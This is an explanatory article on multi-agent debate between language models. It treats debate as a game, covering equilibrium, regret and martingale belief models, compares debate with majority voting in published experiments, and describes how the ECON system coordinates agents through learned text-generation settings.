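# Multi-agent debate between language models as a game: convergence guarantees and computational cost

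## What is multi-agent debate, and what would it mean for it to converge?

In multi-agent debate, several language models (programs that generate text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Each agent is a running instance of a model with its own instructions and record of the exchange. The agents can come from different developers, but in most published debates they are copies of one model and differ only in their instructions and in the randomness of text generation. After one or more rounds, a vote or a judge turns the agents' last answers into a single output.

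Multi-agent debate is meant to let agents catch each other's mistakes, as people in a discussion sometimes do. Some researchers treat the exchange as a mathematical game, because game theory defines stable outcomes exactly and has theorems about when they exist. Even if a stable outcome exists, the agents may not reach it, it may not be correct, and the debate may not be worth the computation it requires.

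### The basic procedure

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) describe the version of multi-agent debate that much later work builds on in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Each agent first answers the question alone, then receives the other agents' answers and a prompt to use them as additional information and answer again. This exchange repeats for a set number of rounds. In one example, the agents start with two different answers, 225 and 595, and settle on 595.

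Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write the same procedure in symbols. Let $y_{i,t}$ be the answer of agent $i$ after round $t$, so $y_{i,0}$ is the answer the agent gave alone. In each later round, the agent receives the question and the previous round's answers from its neighbours (the agents whose output it can see, itself included) and produces $y_{i,t}$. After $T$ rounds, a voting rule returns the most frequent final answer. If $T$ is zero, the agents only vote, which makes it easy to measure what debate adds.

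In a second early design, from *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023), agents argue "tit for tat" while a judge manages the debate and extracts a final answer. The design was meant to address a weakness in self-reflection, where one model criticises its own output. Once the model is confident in an answer, it stops producing new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. Debate worked best with modest opposition between the agents, and the judge might not be fair when the agents were different models.

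Researchers have not agreed on which of these features make something a debate. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies published up to July 2025 and found that only some definitions require a common final answer, and that none is generally accepted. Its working definition is that two or more agents discuss the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over multiple rounds. This excludes a single model reflecting on its own work and a pipeline in which each agent does a separate part of the job. Among the 151 designs in those studies, the agents decided collectively in 52.3% and a judge decided in 39.1%. Of the 97 designs with an explicit rule for picking the answer, 46.4% used a majority vote, while 20.6% kept the agents going until all of them agreed, usually with a cap on rounds.

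The designs also differ in when agents speak. In 47.0% of them, all agents write at the same time, each working from the previous round. In 42.4%, agents take turns, so an early answer can anchor the ones that follow. Few studies control for speaking order.

### Tokens, voting and two complaints

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually charge by the token. Debate uses a lot of tokens because, in every round, each agent writes a new answer and reads the other agents' answers. With five agents that all see each other's work, each round involves twenty readings of another agent's answer.

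*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) described a much simpler method before multi-agent debate appeared. The method samples many outputs independently from a single model, each with reasoning followed by an answer, and keeps the most frequent final answer regardless of the reasoning. If five samples end in 12, 12, 15, 12 and 9, the answer is 12. The hypothesis is that correct lines of reasoning agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones do. The method needs answers that a program can compare and count, so it suits arithmetic better than essays.

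With 40 samples per question, self-consistency raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to its own output, but accuracy was almost unchanged (74.1%) because the model gave nearly the same probability to all its solutions, good and bad. This result still bears on debate because it showed that an agent's own probabilities were a poor guide to which answer should win.

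Self-consistency is the natural baseline for debate because the agents' independent answers in round 0 are already a set of samples, so one could take a majority vote over them and stop. Later rounds use more tokens, so they are worthwhile only if they improve on that vote.

Du and colleagues acknowledged that debate takes more computation and that some debates settled on wrong answers. They also wrote that debate "can be seen as a multi-agent game, where convergence is not guaranteed". Two years later, *From Debate to Equilibrium* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposed ECON, a system meant to reduce computation and guarantee convergence by steering the agents towards an equilibrium without having them read each other's answers.

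### Games, equilibrium and regret

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* adds in its definition that the outcome may be one that no player intended. A group of agents that agrees on a mistake could be an example.

*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes systems of language models through four elements of a game. The players are the agents. A strategy is a player's plan for what to do, and it may include chance, such as giving one answer 70% of the time and another 30%. The payoff is a number that scores the result for that player. Information is what each player knows when it chooses. A language model's move can be any piece of text, so researchers who want to prove something usually replace the enormous set of possible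 moves with a smaller one.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In symbols:

$$U_i(\sigma_i^*, \sigma_{-i}^*) \;\ge\; U_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } \sigma_i$$

Here $U_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff, $\sigma_i^*$ is its equilibrium strategy, and $\sigma_{-i}^*$ denotes the other players' equilibrium strategies. The left side is the player's expected payoff if it keeps its equilibrium strategy, and the right side is its expected payoff if it switches. The inequality compares only payoffs, so truth matters only if the game's designer made the payoffs depend on it. An ordinary debate has no assigned payoffs, so modeling one as a game requires defining them.

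Agents in a debate also know different things, since each has its own line of reasoning and perhaps documents that the others lack. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players*, Harsanyi (1967) modeled this by giving each player a probability distribution over whatever it does not know, including what the other players know. If all those distributions could have come from one shared starting distribution, the game is equivalent to an ordinary one with complete information. In Part II, Harsanyi proved that the Nash equilibria of that equivalent game match what he called the Bayesian equilibrium points of the original.

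The usual name today is Bayesian Nash equilibrium. A strategy becomes a rule that assigns an action to each piece of private information a player might have, and the inequality above compares payoffs averaged over what the others might privately know. In ECON, an agent's private information is its own history of actions and observations.

An equilibrium is a state that no player has reason to leave, but its definition doesn't describe how players reach it. To study that, theorists use regret, the total payoff a player has lost so far compared with a stated benchmark. Suppose the benchmark would earn 0.9 per question. If an agent always earns 0.8, its regret grows linearly, by 0.1 per question, and the agent never improves. If its total regret after $T$ questions is instead $\sqrt{T}$, it has lost 10 after 100 questions, or 0.1 per question, and 100 after 10,000 questions, or 0.01 per question.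 This second kind of regret is called sublinear because it grows more slowly than the number of questions, so the average loss shrinks towards zero.

Xie and colleagues measure each ECON agent's regret against the best payoff it could get when the other agents play their equilibrium strategies. An agent with low regret does nearly as well as it would at that equilibrium, so if the equilibrium is bad, the agent can have low regret and still do poorly.

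### Three meanings of convergence

Papers on debate use "convergence" for at least three different things, and a proof of one does not carry over to the others.

In the simplest sense, a debate over a single question converges if, after some round, every agent keeps repeating its previous answer. The agents need not agree, since two agents can each keep a different answer indefinitely. A debate that reaches its round limit may stop without having converged. In *MADIAVE* (2025), pairs of models debated product attributes, such as the shape of a pendant, and often reached consensus within one or two rounds. Some pairs converged on the right answer and some on a wrong one, while in others at least one agent kept switching.

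Debate can reduce agreement between agents. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) counted the questions on which no answer had a majority. Among 500 questions from one dataset, the number rose from 2 (0.4%) before the agents saw each other's work to 76 (15.2%) after one round of standard debate. On a second, harder dataset, the share rose from 5.6% to 14.2%.

Convergence can also mean that the agents' beliefs stop changing. A belief here is a set of probabilities over the possible answers, and in the model of Choi and colleagues each written answer is a random draw from it. Someone who sees only the answers can therefore misjudge whether a belief has changed. An agent that holds steady at 70% for one answer and 30% for another will give different answers in two consecutive rounds 42% of the time. Another agent might write the same answer in each round while its probability for that answer falls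 from 90% to 60%.

A changed answer is weak evidence of persuasion, because an agent may revise its answer when a prompt merely tells it to reconsider, without showing it any other agent's answer (*Not All Flips Are Conformity*, 2026). To separate the effect of peers from that of the prompt, the study took cases in which an agent had kept its answer when told to reconsider, then showed the agent only which answers its peers had chosen. In 29.3% of these cases, the agent switched to a peer's answer. Some switches corrected an error, some introduced one, and others replaced one wrong answer with another.

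The third meaning concerns learning over many questions. Agents, or a component that controls them, adjust their strategies after each question based on the payoff, and the strategies converge if they approach an equilibrium. ECON's guarantee is of this kind. It does not apply to ordinary debate, which lacks this learning across questions. In 94.7% of the designs that Motger and colleagues surveyed, an agent's memory covers the current debate, and very few designs carry anything over to the next one. A theorem about strategies after long training also does not imply that three agents arguing over one question will agree by the third round.

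Learning can fail to settle even when an equilibrium exists, because there may be more than one. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the successor to ECON, describes agents that could follow any of several workable conventions. One agent may act as if the group were splitting the task into parts, while another acts as if everybody were solving the whole task and merging the results. Either convention would work if all the agents followed it. Without a rule for choosing one, the group can swing back and forth between conventions or drift from one to another as training goes on.

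### A game that rewards agreement

A stable outcome need not be a true one. For example, two agents might face a question with a right answer, R, and a wrong answer, W, where each earns 1 if their answers match and 0 if they differ. If both answer W, the outcome is stable because an agent that switched to R alone would earn 0 instead of 1.

| | Agent B answers R | Agent B answers W |
|---|---|---|
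| **Agent A answers R** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent A answers W** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both agents answer R, an agent that switches alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Both answering W is also an equilibrium with the same payoffs, because an agent that switches alone to the correct answer still lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. In a third equilibrium, each agent picks R or W at random with equal odds, and they match half the time. With ten possible answers instead of two, there would be ten equilibria of full agreement, nine of them on wrong answers.

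Private information about the right answer can make honest reporting an equilibrium, but it does not rule out equilibria in which agents ignore the question. Suppose options X and Y are equally likely to be right, and each agent's own reasoning reaches the right one 80% of the time, independently of the other's. If both agents report the answer their reasoning reaches, they match 68% of the time, and neither gains by doing anything else, so honest reporting is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The rule "always answer X" is also an equilibrium. Under that rule the agents always match, so their expected payoff rises from 0.68 to 1, but their accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. Training that only raised this payoff would push them towards ignoring the question.

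Rewarding each agent for being right, regardless of the other's answer, removes the problem in this example. Honest reporting then earns 0.8 on average, and every other strategy earns less. But these rewards require knowing the right answer. Answer keys exist for training questions but not for the questions people actually want answered, where the agents' agreement may be the only visible signal.

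Agents can also agree on a wrong answer in ordinary debates, which have no explicit payoffs. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) tested the common rule of stopping as soon as all the agents agree. On engineering questions, debates under this rule ended after 1.8 rounds on average, and the unanimous answer was right 82.6% of the time. The rule had no way to detect the other 17.4% of cases, in which the agents agreed on a wrong answer.

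## Does ordinary debate settle, and does settling bring it closer to the right answer?

Agents in an ordinary debate receive no payoffs and don't learn across questions, so whether the debate settles depends on how they react to the answers they read. Researchers have studied this by replacing language models with simplified mathematical agents. Two of their theorems reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about how strongly a right answer influences the agents that read it. Choi and colleagues proved that debate doesn't change an agent's expected accuracy, while Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, proved that debate beats a majority vote.

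### Agents that count answers

In the model of Choi and colleagues, each agent holds a positive number for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total. An agent with the numbers (3, 2) gives the first answer 60% of the time. Formally, the numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. The agent draws one set of probabilities from it, then uses those probabilities to draw an answer.

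After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's number for every neighbour that gave it:

$$\alpha_{i,t} = \alpha_{i,t-1} + c_{i,t}, \qquad p_{i,t} = \frac{\alpha_{i,t}^{(1)}}{\sum_k \alpha_{i,t}^{(k)}}$$

Here $\alpha_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s list of numbers after round $t$, and $c_{i,t}$ counts the answers the agent has just read. Answer 1 is correct, so $p_{i,t}$ is both the agent's belief in the correct answer and its chance of giving that answer.

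Suppose an agent with the numbers (3, 2), where the first answer is correct, reads one answer from a peer with the same belief. With probability 0.6 the peer is right, the numbers become (4, 2), and the belief rises from 0.6 to 0.667. With probability 0.4 the peer is wrong, the numbers become (3, 3), and the belief falls to 0.5. The expected new belief is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same as before. A random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale.

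The general proof takes one line. Let $S$ be the total of the agent's numbers, $p$ its belief, and $n$ the number of answers it reads. If its neighbours' average belief is also $p$, it expects to read $np$ correct answers, so its expected new belief is

$$\frac{Sp + np}{S + n} = p$$

The proof requires a symmetry condition, which is that each agent's belief equals the average belief in its neighbourhood. Identical agents that all read each other's answers meet this condition because they start with the same numbers and add the same counts. Agents that read only some of the others' answers may not meet it. In an example from Choi and colleagues, three agents in a line each start with (1, 1), and only an agent at one end answers correctly. After they read their neighbours' answers, their beliefs in the correct answer are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The middle agent's neighbourhood average is 0.383,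 which is below its own belief of 0.4, so its belief will tend to fall in the next round. When agents differ but all read each other's answers, individual beliefs can drift, but the group's pooled belief is still a martingale if every agent's numbers have the same total.

Beliefs do settle in this model, because a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must converge. If five agents start with counts of (3, 2), the first round adds five counts to each agent's total of five, but the tenth adds five to a total of 50, so later rounds barely change their beliefs. The value at which beliefs settle is random, with an average of 0.6, and usually falls short of certainty. Two of these agents would give different answers 48% of the time before the debate and still about 42% of the time in the long run.

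Debate can make the vote that follows it less accurate even when it leaves the agents' average accuracy unchanged. Voting works well when agents make their mistakes independently. If five agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate in the counting model, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but their beliefs have moved together, so the majority is right only 66.7% of the time.

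Choi and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the accuracy of voting without debate. The bound approaches 100% as the number of agents grows, provided the correct answer is the single most likely one. It is weak for small groups. For five agents that are each right 60% of the time, it guarantees an accuracy of only 9.5%, so the support for a vote among five agents comes from exact calculations like the one above and from experiments.

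### Real debates agree faster

Language models often reach agreement much sooner than these counting agents. Hu and colleagues ran debates among seven copies of a model on JudgeBench, a dataset that tests how well models judge other models' answers. The number of correct agents varied widely at the start but was usually zero or seven by round 2. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) also reports that a single round erased the disagreement that could have flagged doubtful answers for checking. However, *The Consistency Illusion* found that debate left more questions without a majority on some datasets.

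*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) explains this lock-in with a model from the physics of magnets, in which each particle points one of two ways and tends to align with the others. An agent's initial bias corresponds to an outside field, its conformity to the attraction between particles, and the randomness of text generation to heat. When randomness is low and conformity passes a threshold, the group locks into a shared and often biased answer. Mixing different agents makes this less likely. The model allows only two answers, so it leaves out the reasoning agents write to defend them.

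When agents agree quickly, their mistakes are harder to detect. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) ran three-round debates among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. All five agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with only 2.4% when the five answers were independent.

### Debate against voting in experiments

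Choi and colleagues tested their theory with five copies of each of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The seven tasks covered arithmetic, school mathematics (GSM8K), medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense and choosing the more helpful of two replies. The table gives average accuracy when every agent reads all the others' answers. The rows that exclude arithmetic are recalculated from the published scores.

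| | One agent | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds | Vote, no debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, all seven tasks | 72.0% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 76.9% |
| Qwen, without arithmetic | 70.5% | 73.4% | 71.1% | 73.2% |
| Llama, all seven tasks | 62.0% | 69.3% | 67.6% | 72.4% |
| Llama, without arithmetic | 60.2% | 67.2% | 64.7% | 69.7% |

Voting has the best average for both models, but Qwen's result depends on 100 arithmetic questions, on which voting scored 99% and two-round debate 76%. On the other six tasks, the two methods are about even for Qwen. For Llama, voting still leads when the arithmetic questions are excluded. In every row, five rounds of debate did worse than two.

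The gap between voting and debate was small for stronger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, voting scored 94.3% on GSM8K and two rounds of debate scored 94.0%. Three GPT-4 agents scored 87.2% on common-sense questions by voting and 87.9% after one round of debate, while on arithmetic voting scored 99.7% and debate 98.7%. Giving the Qwen2.5-7B agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, helped debate on medical questions, where it scored 84.2% compared with 82.4% for voting. With roles such as lawyer and economist on GSM8K, debate scored 80.3% compared with 93.7% for voting.

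Earlier papers reported that debate beats voting, and Choi and colleagues traced part of the difference to how programs extract an answer from an agent's text. With the extraction method from the original debate paper, debate beat voting on GSM8K by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of the apparent benefit of debate may therefore have come from answers that were easier to extract.

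The experiments support the martingale theorem less firmly. Choi and colleagues measured the average accuracy of individual agents after each debate round and described the trend as essentially flat. Qwen's accuracy did stay at about 80% on medicine from round 1 to round 5, but it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. The measurements also start after the agents have read each other's answers once. On arithmetic, a Qwen agent working alone scored 81.4%, while the agents averaged 54.0% after the first debate round. That first exchange seems to have lowered accuracy much more than a neutral process would.

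### When accuracy drifts

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi analyses a simpler model that allows drift. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right at one fixed rate, and a right agent becomes wrong at another. Suppose the rates are 0.3 and 0.1. If $p_t$ is the average accuracy before round $t$, then

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + 0.3(1-p_t) - 0.1\,p_t$$

Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability 0.3, and a right agent switches to a wrong answer with probability 0.1. Accuracy stops changing when gains equal losses, at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, and each round closes 40% of the remaining distance to that level. A group that starts at 0.60 rises to 0.66 and then to about 0.70, while a group that starts at 0.90 falls to 0.84 and then to about 0.80. The same debate procedure can therefore help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones, even though a wrong agent is three times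 as likely to switch as a right one.

Only the average settles in this model, since individual agents keep switching between right and wrong. The model also assumes that the rates at which agents improve or are misled do not depend on how many peers are right, which is doubtful for agents that follow majorities. Suppose instead that each agent copies a randomly chosen peer half the time. If 60% of agents are right, wrong agents improve at a rate of 0.3 and right agents are misled at a rate of 0.2. Gains (0.4 × 0.3) and losses (0.6 × 0.2) are both 0.12, so accuracy stays the same. At 90%, both are 0.045. Copying alone leaves accuracy unchanged whatever its starting level, as in the counting model. With fixed rates, accuracy drifts because agents correct or corrupt an answer regardless of how popular it is.

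Choi and colleagues tested debates in which an agent that reached the correct answer kept it for all remaining rounds, so other agents could not mislead it. This raised Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds from about 71% to 83%. The method requires an answer key and preserves lucky guesses as well as sound corrections, so the gain overstates what better reasoning could achieve. Two practical substitutes, which favoured the majority's answer from the previous round, raised five-round accuracy to 75.2% and 75.8%, still below the 76.9% from voting without debate.

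### Giving right answers more influence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, changed the counting model so that an answer's influence depends on the confidence of the agent that gave it. If a right answer adds 1.5 and a wrong one adds 0.5, the earlier agent with the numbers (3, 2) has an expected belief in the right answer of 0.634 after reading one answer, up from 0.60. If wrong answers come with more confidence and the weights are reversed, its expected belief falls to 0.566. They proved that if more confident answers are more likely to be right, belief in the right answer is a submartingale, meaning that its expected value rises over the debate.

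Language models often sound confident when they are wrong, so this condition may not hold without training. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards, to teach models to report confidence scores from 0 to 10 that matched their accuracy and to use other agents' scores. They tested Qwen and Llama models on eight sets of questions, some of which overlapped. Debates among the trained models beat an ordinary vote in 15 of 16 comparisons, often by a point or two. Llama improved from 29.0% to 35.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that were not used in training. The published comparison does not include an ordinary vote among the trained models, so it cannot fully separate the benefit of exchanging confidence scores from the benefit of extra training.

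They also tried starting debates with more varied answers, by sampling ten first answers and keeping five that include as many different ones as possible. This raised the share of debates in which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. The debate remains a martingale, so any gain has to come from the better starting point.

But a more varied start is not always better. If eight of the ten answers are correct and the other two are different mistakes, the method keeps both mistakes, so only three of the five chosen answers are correct, whereas a random choice would include four on average. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that debates with more distinct starting answers succeed at least as often. Diverse starts beat voting in 11 of the 16 comparisons, but scored more than two points lower than voting for both models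 on the full MMLU, a broad knowledge test. In ordinary debates, Zhu and colleagues found correlations of only 0.07 and 0.02 between initial diversity and the gain from debate.

An agent can also judge the arguments it reads instead of only counting answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds this "private critique" to the counting model as extra counts. Critique helps only when it is more accurate than the agent's current belief. Suppose the agent with (3, 2) reads one peer's answer and adds one count from its critique. If the critique favours the right answer 60% of the time, the expected belief stays at 0.6. If it does so 80% of the time, the expected belief rises to about 0.629.

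The benefit shrinks as the debate goes on, because each new count joins a larger total. If the critique kept the same 20-point advantage, it would add 2.9 points in the first round but only 0.8 in the tenth. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more alike, which makes a vote among them less useful. Liu and colleagues express this as an effective number of voters:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

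Here $N$ is the number of agents and $\rho$ is the correlation between their answers. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.7 independent voters. Together, the two effects could explain why debates often improve in early rounds and then get worse.

To improve a model's critique, Liu and colleagues had it solve each mathematics problem eight times, then showed it two of its own solutions, often with conflicting answers, and rewarded it for reaching the correct answer. They trained it on the original problems at the same time. Training made debates among copies of the model more accurate on competition mathematics, but it also made the model more accurate alone, so some of the improvement came from better first answers. Their theorem assumes that training gives critique an advantage and derives the rise in accuracy from that assumption, so it does not guarantee that training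 will work.

### Can one right answer win?

Hu and colleagues start from a different model, in which an agent interprets the question before answering it. Consider the question of whether Abraham Lincoln wrote the letter in the film *Saving Private Ryan*. An agent that recalls the right scene will probably answer correctly, while one that has another scene in mind may not. Each agent uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to judge which interpretation best explains the question and the responses it has read:

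$$P(\theta \mid x, Z) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is an interpretation, $x$ is the question, $Z$ is the set of responses, and $z_j$ is agent $j$'s response. The theorem that debate beats voting needs several assumptions:

- The right interpretation leads to right answers more often than any other.
- The question itself fits the right interpretation best.
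- Agents never rule an interpretation out in advance.
- Once the interpretation is fixed, the agents' responses are independent.
- At least one initial response fits the right interpretation best. Hu and colleagues call this the seed.

In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) reconcile this theorem with the martingale result by showing that debate is neutral when agents are symmetric but can correct mistakes when something, such as a correct seed, breaks the symmetry. They propose that one agent answer first and consult others only when it is uncertain.

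However, debate does not favour the right answer just because at least one agent starts with it. If five counting agents each have a belief of 0.6 in the right answer, there is a 99% chance that at least one starts with it, yet their expected belief still does not change. For that belief to rise, a right answer must sway the agents who read it more than a wrong one does. This does not happen in the counting model, because agents see only votes. In the model of Hu and colleagues, agents also reconsider how well each interpretation fits the question, which favours the truth in every round. This step plays a similar role to the private critique that Liu and colleagues describe.

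Hu and colleagues also proved that agents do better in the next round after reading a set of responses that contains a seed than after reading one that does not. This is compatible with a martingale. In the (3, 2) example, reading a right answer raises the belief to 0.667 and reading a wrong one lowers it to 0.5, but the average is still 0.6. The proof compares responses with and without a seed, so it does not establish that debating is better than stopping.

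In their experiments, which used seven agents and up to ten rounds, debate beat voting in 15 of 22 comparisons across models and datasets, tied in one and lost in six. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better with debate on all six datasets, by up to 4.1 points. Llama 3.1 8B did 7.8 points worse with debate than with voting on BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks. Most differences were small compared with the statistical uncertainty. The assumptions probably fail for some models and tasks, because debate would have an advantage in every case if they always held.

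### The pull of the majority

In the same interpretation model, a wrong majority can also prevail. Suppose the right and wrong interpretations start out equally likely. One response is twice as likely under the right interpretation, and four others are each twice as likely under the wrong one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the right interpretation are then 2 to 16, a probability of about 11%. The one response supporting it raises that probability from about 6%, but the group will still probably choose the wrong answer.

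Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, had already proved results of this kind. As the number of identical agents grows, the chance that a round changes their most likely interpretation approaches zero. If enough responses share an interpretation, they outweigh the question and every other response, because Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence from each one. Even if the question favours the right interpretation by 100 to 1, seven responses that each favour the wrong one by 2 to 1 outweigh it, because $2^7$ is 128.

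This calculation treats each response as separate evidence. Copies of one model share the same training, so seven similar responses may be one mistake repeated seven times. Estornell and Liu proved that average accuracy after debate falls as more agents share a misconception. Adding different models may not help much if they learned the same error from similar training data.

To test the majority's influence, Estornell and Liu scripted the previous round of a debate. They gave an agent 11 responses, some supporting a randomly chosen answer and the rest supporting another. The more responses supported an answer, the more likely the agent was to repeat it. Since the answers were random, the agents were responding to popularity and not only to correctness. Showing the agents only the five most varied responses weakened the effect.

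Estornell and Liu combined this pruning with keeping the responses most relevant to the question and asking a model to find and correct misconceptions before the next round. On high-school-level exam questions, one GPT-3.5 agent scored 73%, while six agents scored 74% after ordinary debate and 79% with all three changes. On arithmetic, the scores were 53%, 88% and 93%. Some of the changes lowered accuracy when used alone. The comparison leaves out a majority vote over the six agents' first answers, so the large arithmetic gain could come partly from having six attempts instead of one.

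## How does ECON turn language models into players of a game?

Estornell and Liu weakened the majority's influence by filtering the answers that agents read. ECON (Efficient Coordination via Nash Equilibrium), which Xie and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, instead prevents agents from reading each other's answers. Several execution models answer a question separately, while a coordinator guides them and merges their answers. The moves in the game are the settings for each execution model's text generation, which small neural networks learn to choose during training.

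Training never changes the language models' parameters, so an execution model learns no new facts or methods. The learned settings only change how it samples from the answers it could already give.

### Players, types and actions

Xie and colleagues describe the game as a decentralised, partially observable Markov decision process. At each step of such a process, the world is in some state, and each agent observes part of it and chooses an action. The agents then receive rewards, and the world moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the chances of reaching each new state depend only on the current state and the agents' actions. In symbols, the process is

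$$(I, S, A, O, P, \Omega, R, \gamma)$$

Here $I$ is the set of agents, $S$ the possible states (which include the question and the dialogue so far), $A$ the agents' possible actions and $O$ their possible observations. $P$ gives the probabilities of moving between states, $\Omega$ determines what each agent observes, and $R$ sets the rewards. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. ECON sets it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

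In the standard version of this process, all agents share one reward. ECON gives each agent its own, so their interests can differ, as in a game. The terms of game theory then correspond to parts of the system:

| Game theory | ECON |
|---|---|
| Player | An execution model or the coordinator |
| Type (private information) | The agent's history of its own actions and observations |
| Action | A pair of text-generation settings |
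| Belief | A list of numbers that a small network computes from the history |
| Strategy | A rule that assigns probabilities to actions, given the history |
| Payoff | The expected sum of the agent's discounted rewards |

In their conference slides, Xie and colleagues introduce types and beliefs with a card game. Three players each draw one of 13 cards, and a player should say yes if it thinks it has the highest. The player's card is its type. A player with a 9 has the highest card with probability 8/12 × 7/11, or 42%, so it says no. With a 10, the probability is 55%, so the player says yes. If the first player says no, the others can infer that its card is a 9 or lower. For a player with an 8, this raises the probability of having the highest card from 32% to 48%.

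No such rule connects a language model's private information to the text it writes, and the slides give this as the reason for adding a coordinator. ECON's beliefs also differ from those in the card game, where a belief is a probability that anyone can calculate and check. In ECON, a belief is a list of 128 numbers, or 256 for the largest model, with no fixed meaning. The numbers may capture something about how the other agents behave, but no training loss in the paper compares them with what those agents do.

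The belief network converts this list, $\mathbf{b}_i$, into the two settings that make up agent $i$'s action:

$$T_i = T_{\min} + (T_{\max} - T_{\min})\,\sigma(W_T\mathbf{b}_i + b_T)$$

$$p_i = p_{\min} + (p_{\max} - p_{\min})\,\sigma(W_p\mathbf{b}_i + b_p)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offsets $b_T$ and $b_p$. The first setting, $T_i$, is the temperature, which controls how random the text is and ranges from 0.1 to 2.0. Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives one next token a probability of 80% and another 20%. At temperature 2.0, the probabilities become 67% and 33%. At 0.1, the model almost always picks the more likely token.

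Xie and colleagues define the second setting, $p_i$, in two ways. In the main text it is a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens. In the notation table it is top-p, which limits the model to the smallest set of most likely next tokens whose combined probability reaches $p_i$. The range of 0.1 to 0.9 fits top-p better, because repetition penalties usually start at 1, which means no penalty. But in their released code, $p_i$ is the repetition penalty and top-p stays at 0.9. In DICE, ECON's successor, they list the two as separate controls.

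A Bayesian Nash equilibrium of this game is therefore a set of rules for choosing settings rather than a set of answers, so the agents' answers could still differ or be wrong at equilibrium.

Xie and colleagues include the coordinator in the set of agents, but it is not a player in the usual sense. Their training algorithm gives belief networks, settings and rewards only to the execution models. The coordinator is a frozen model that follows fixed prompts, although it influences every execution model's reward.

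### From question to answer

ECON's standard setup has one coordinator and three execution models, and in the main experiments all four are copies of the same language model. One of the paper's examples is a school mathematics problem about how much John spends when he buys three pizzas for $12 each and tips the delivery person 20% of the total.

The coordinator first writes a short strategy and a format for the answer. For the pizza problem, the strategy is to calculate the subtotal, work out 20% of it for the tip, and add the two. The format has one line each for the pizza cost, the tip and the total, with question marks in place of the numbers. The strategy and format together take 35 tokens. The prompt sets a limit of 50 tokens for the strategy, and the system requests a new one if the coordinator exceeds 70. In the paper's 15 examples, the strategy and format together take between 23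 and 39 tokens, and none of them states the answer.

Each execution model then receives the question, strategy and format, and its belief network chooses the model's settings. The prompt also tells the model to form a belief about how the others will answer and to align its solution with a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The model might not follow this instruction, and the formal game concerns the choice of settings, not the model's reasoning about equilibrium.

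Suppose two of the models answer $43.20, which is correct, while the third answers $38.40 because it calculated the tip on only one pizza. The coordinator reads all three answers, scores each between 0 and 1, and combines the parts it selects as best into a final answer. Unlike a majority vote, this lets the coordinator choose the minority answer or write one that none of the models gave. The process takes five calls to a language model: one for the strategy, three for the answers and one for the merge.

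Since the execution models don't read each other's work, the third model's mistake cannot mislead the other two. But all three follow the same strategy from the coordinator, so if it had told them to calculate the tip on one pizza, they would probably all have answered $38.40. The coordinator would then have reviewed those answers with its own faulty strategy in its prompt.

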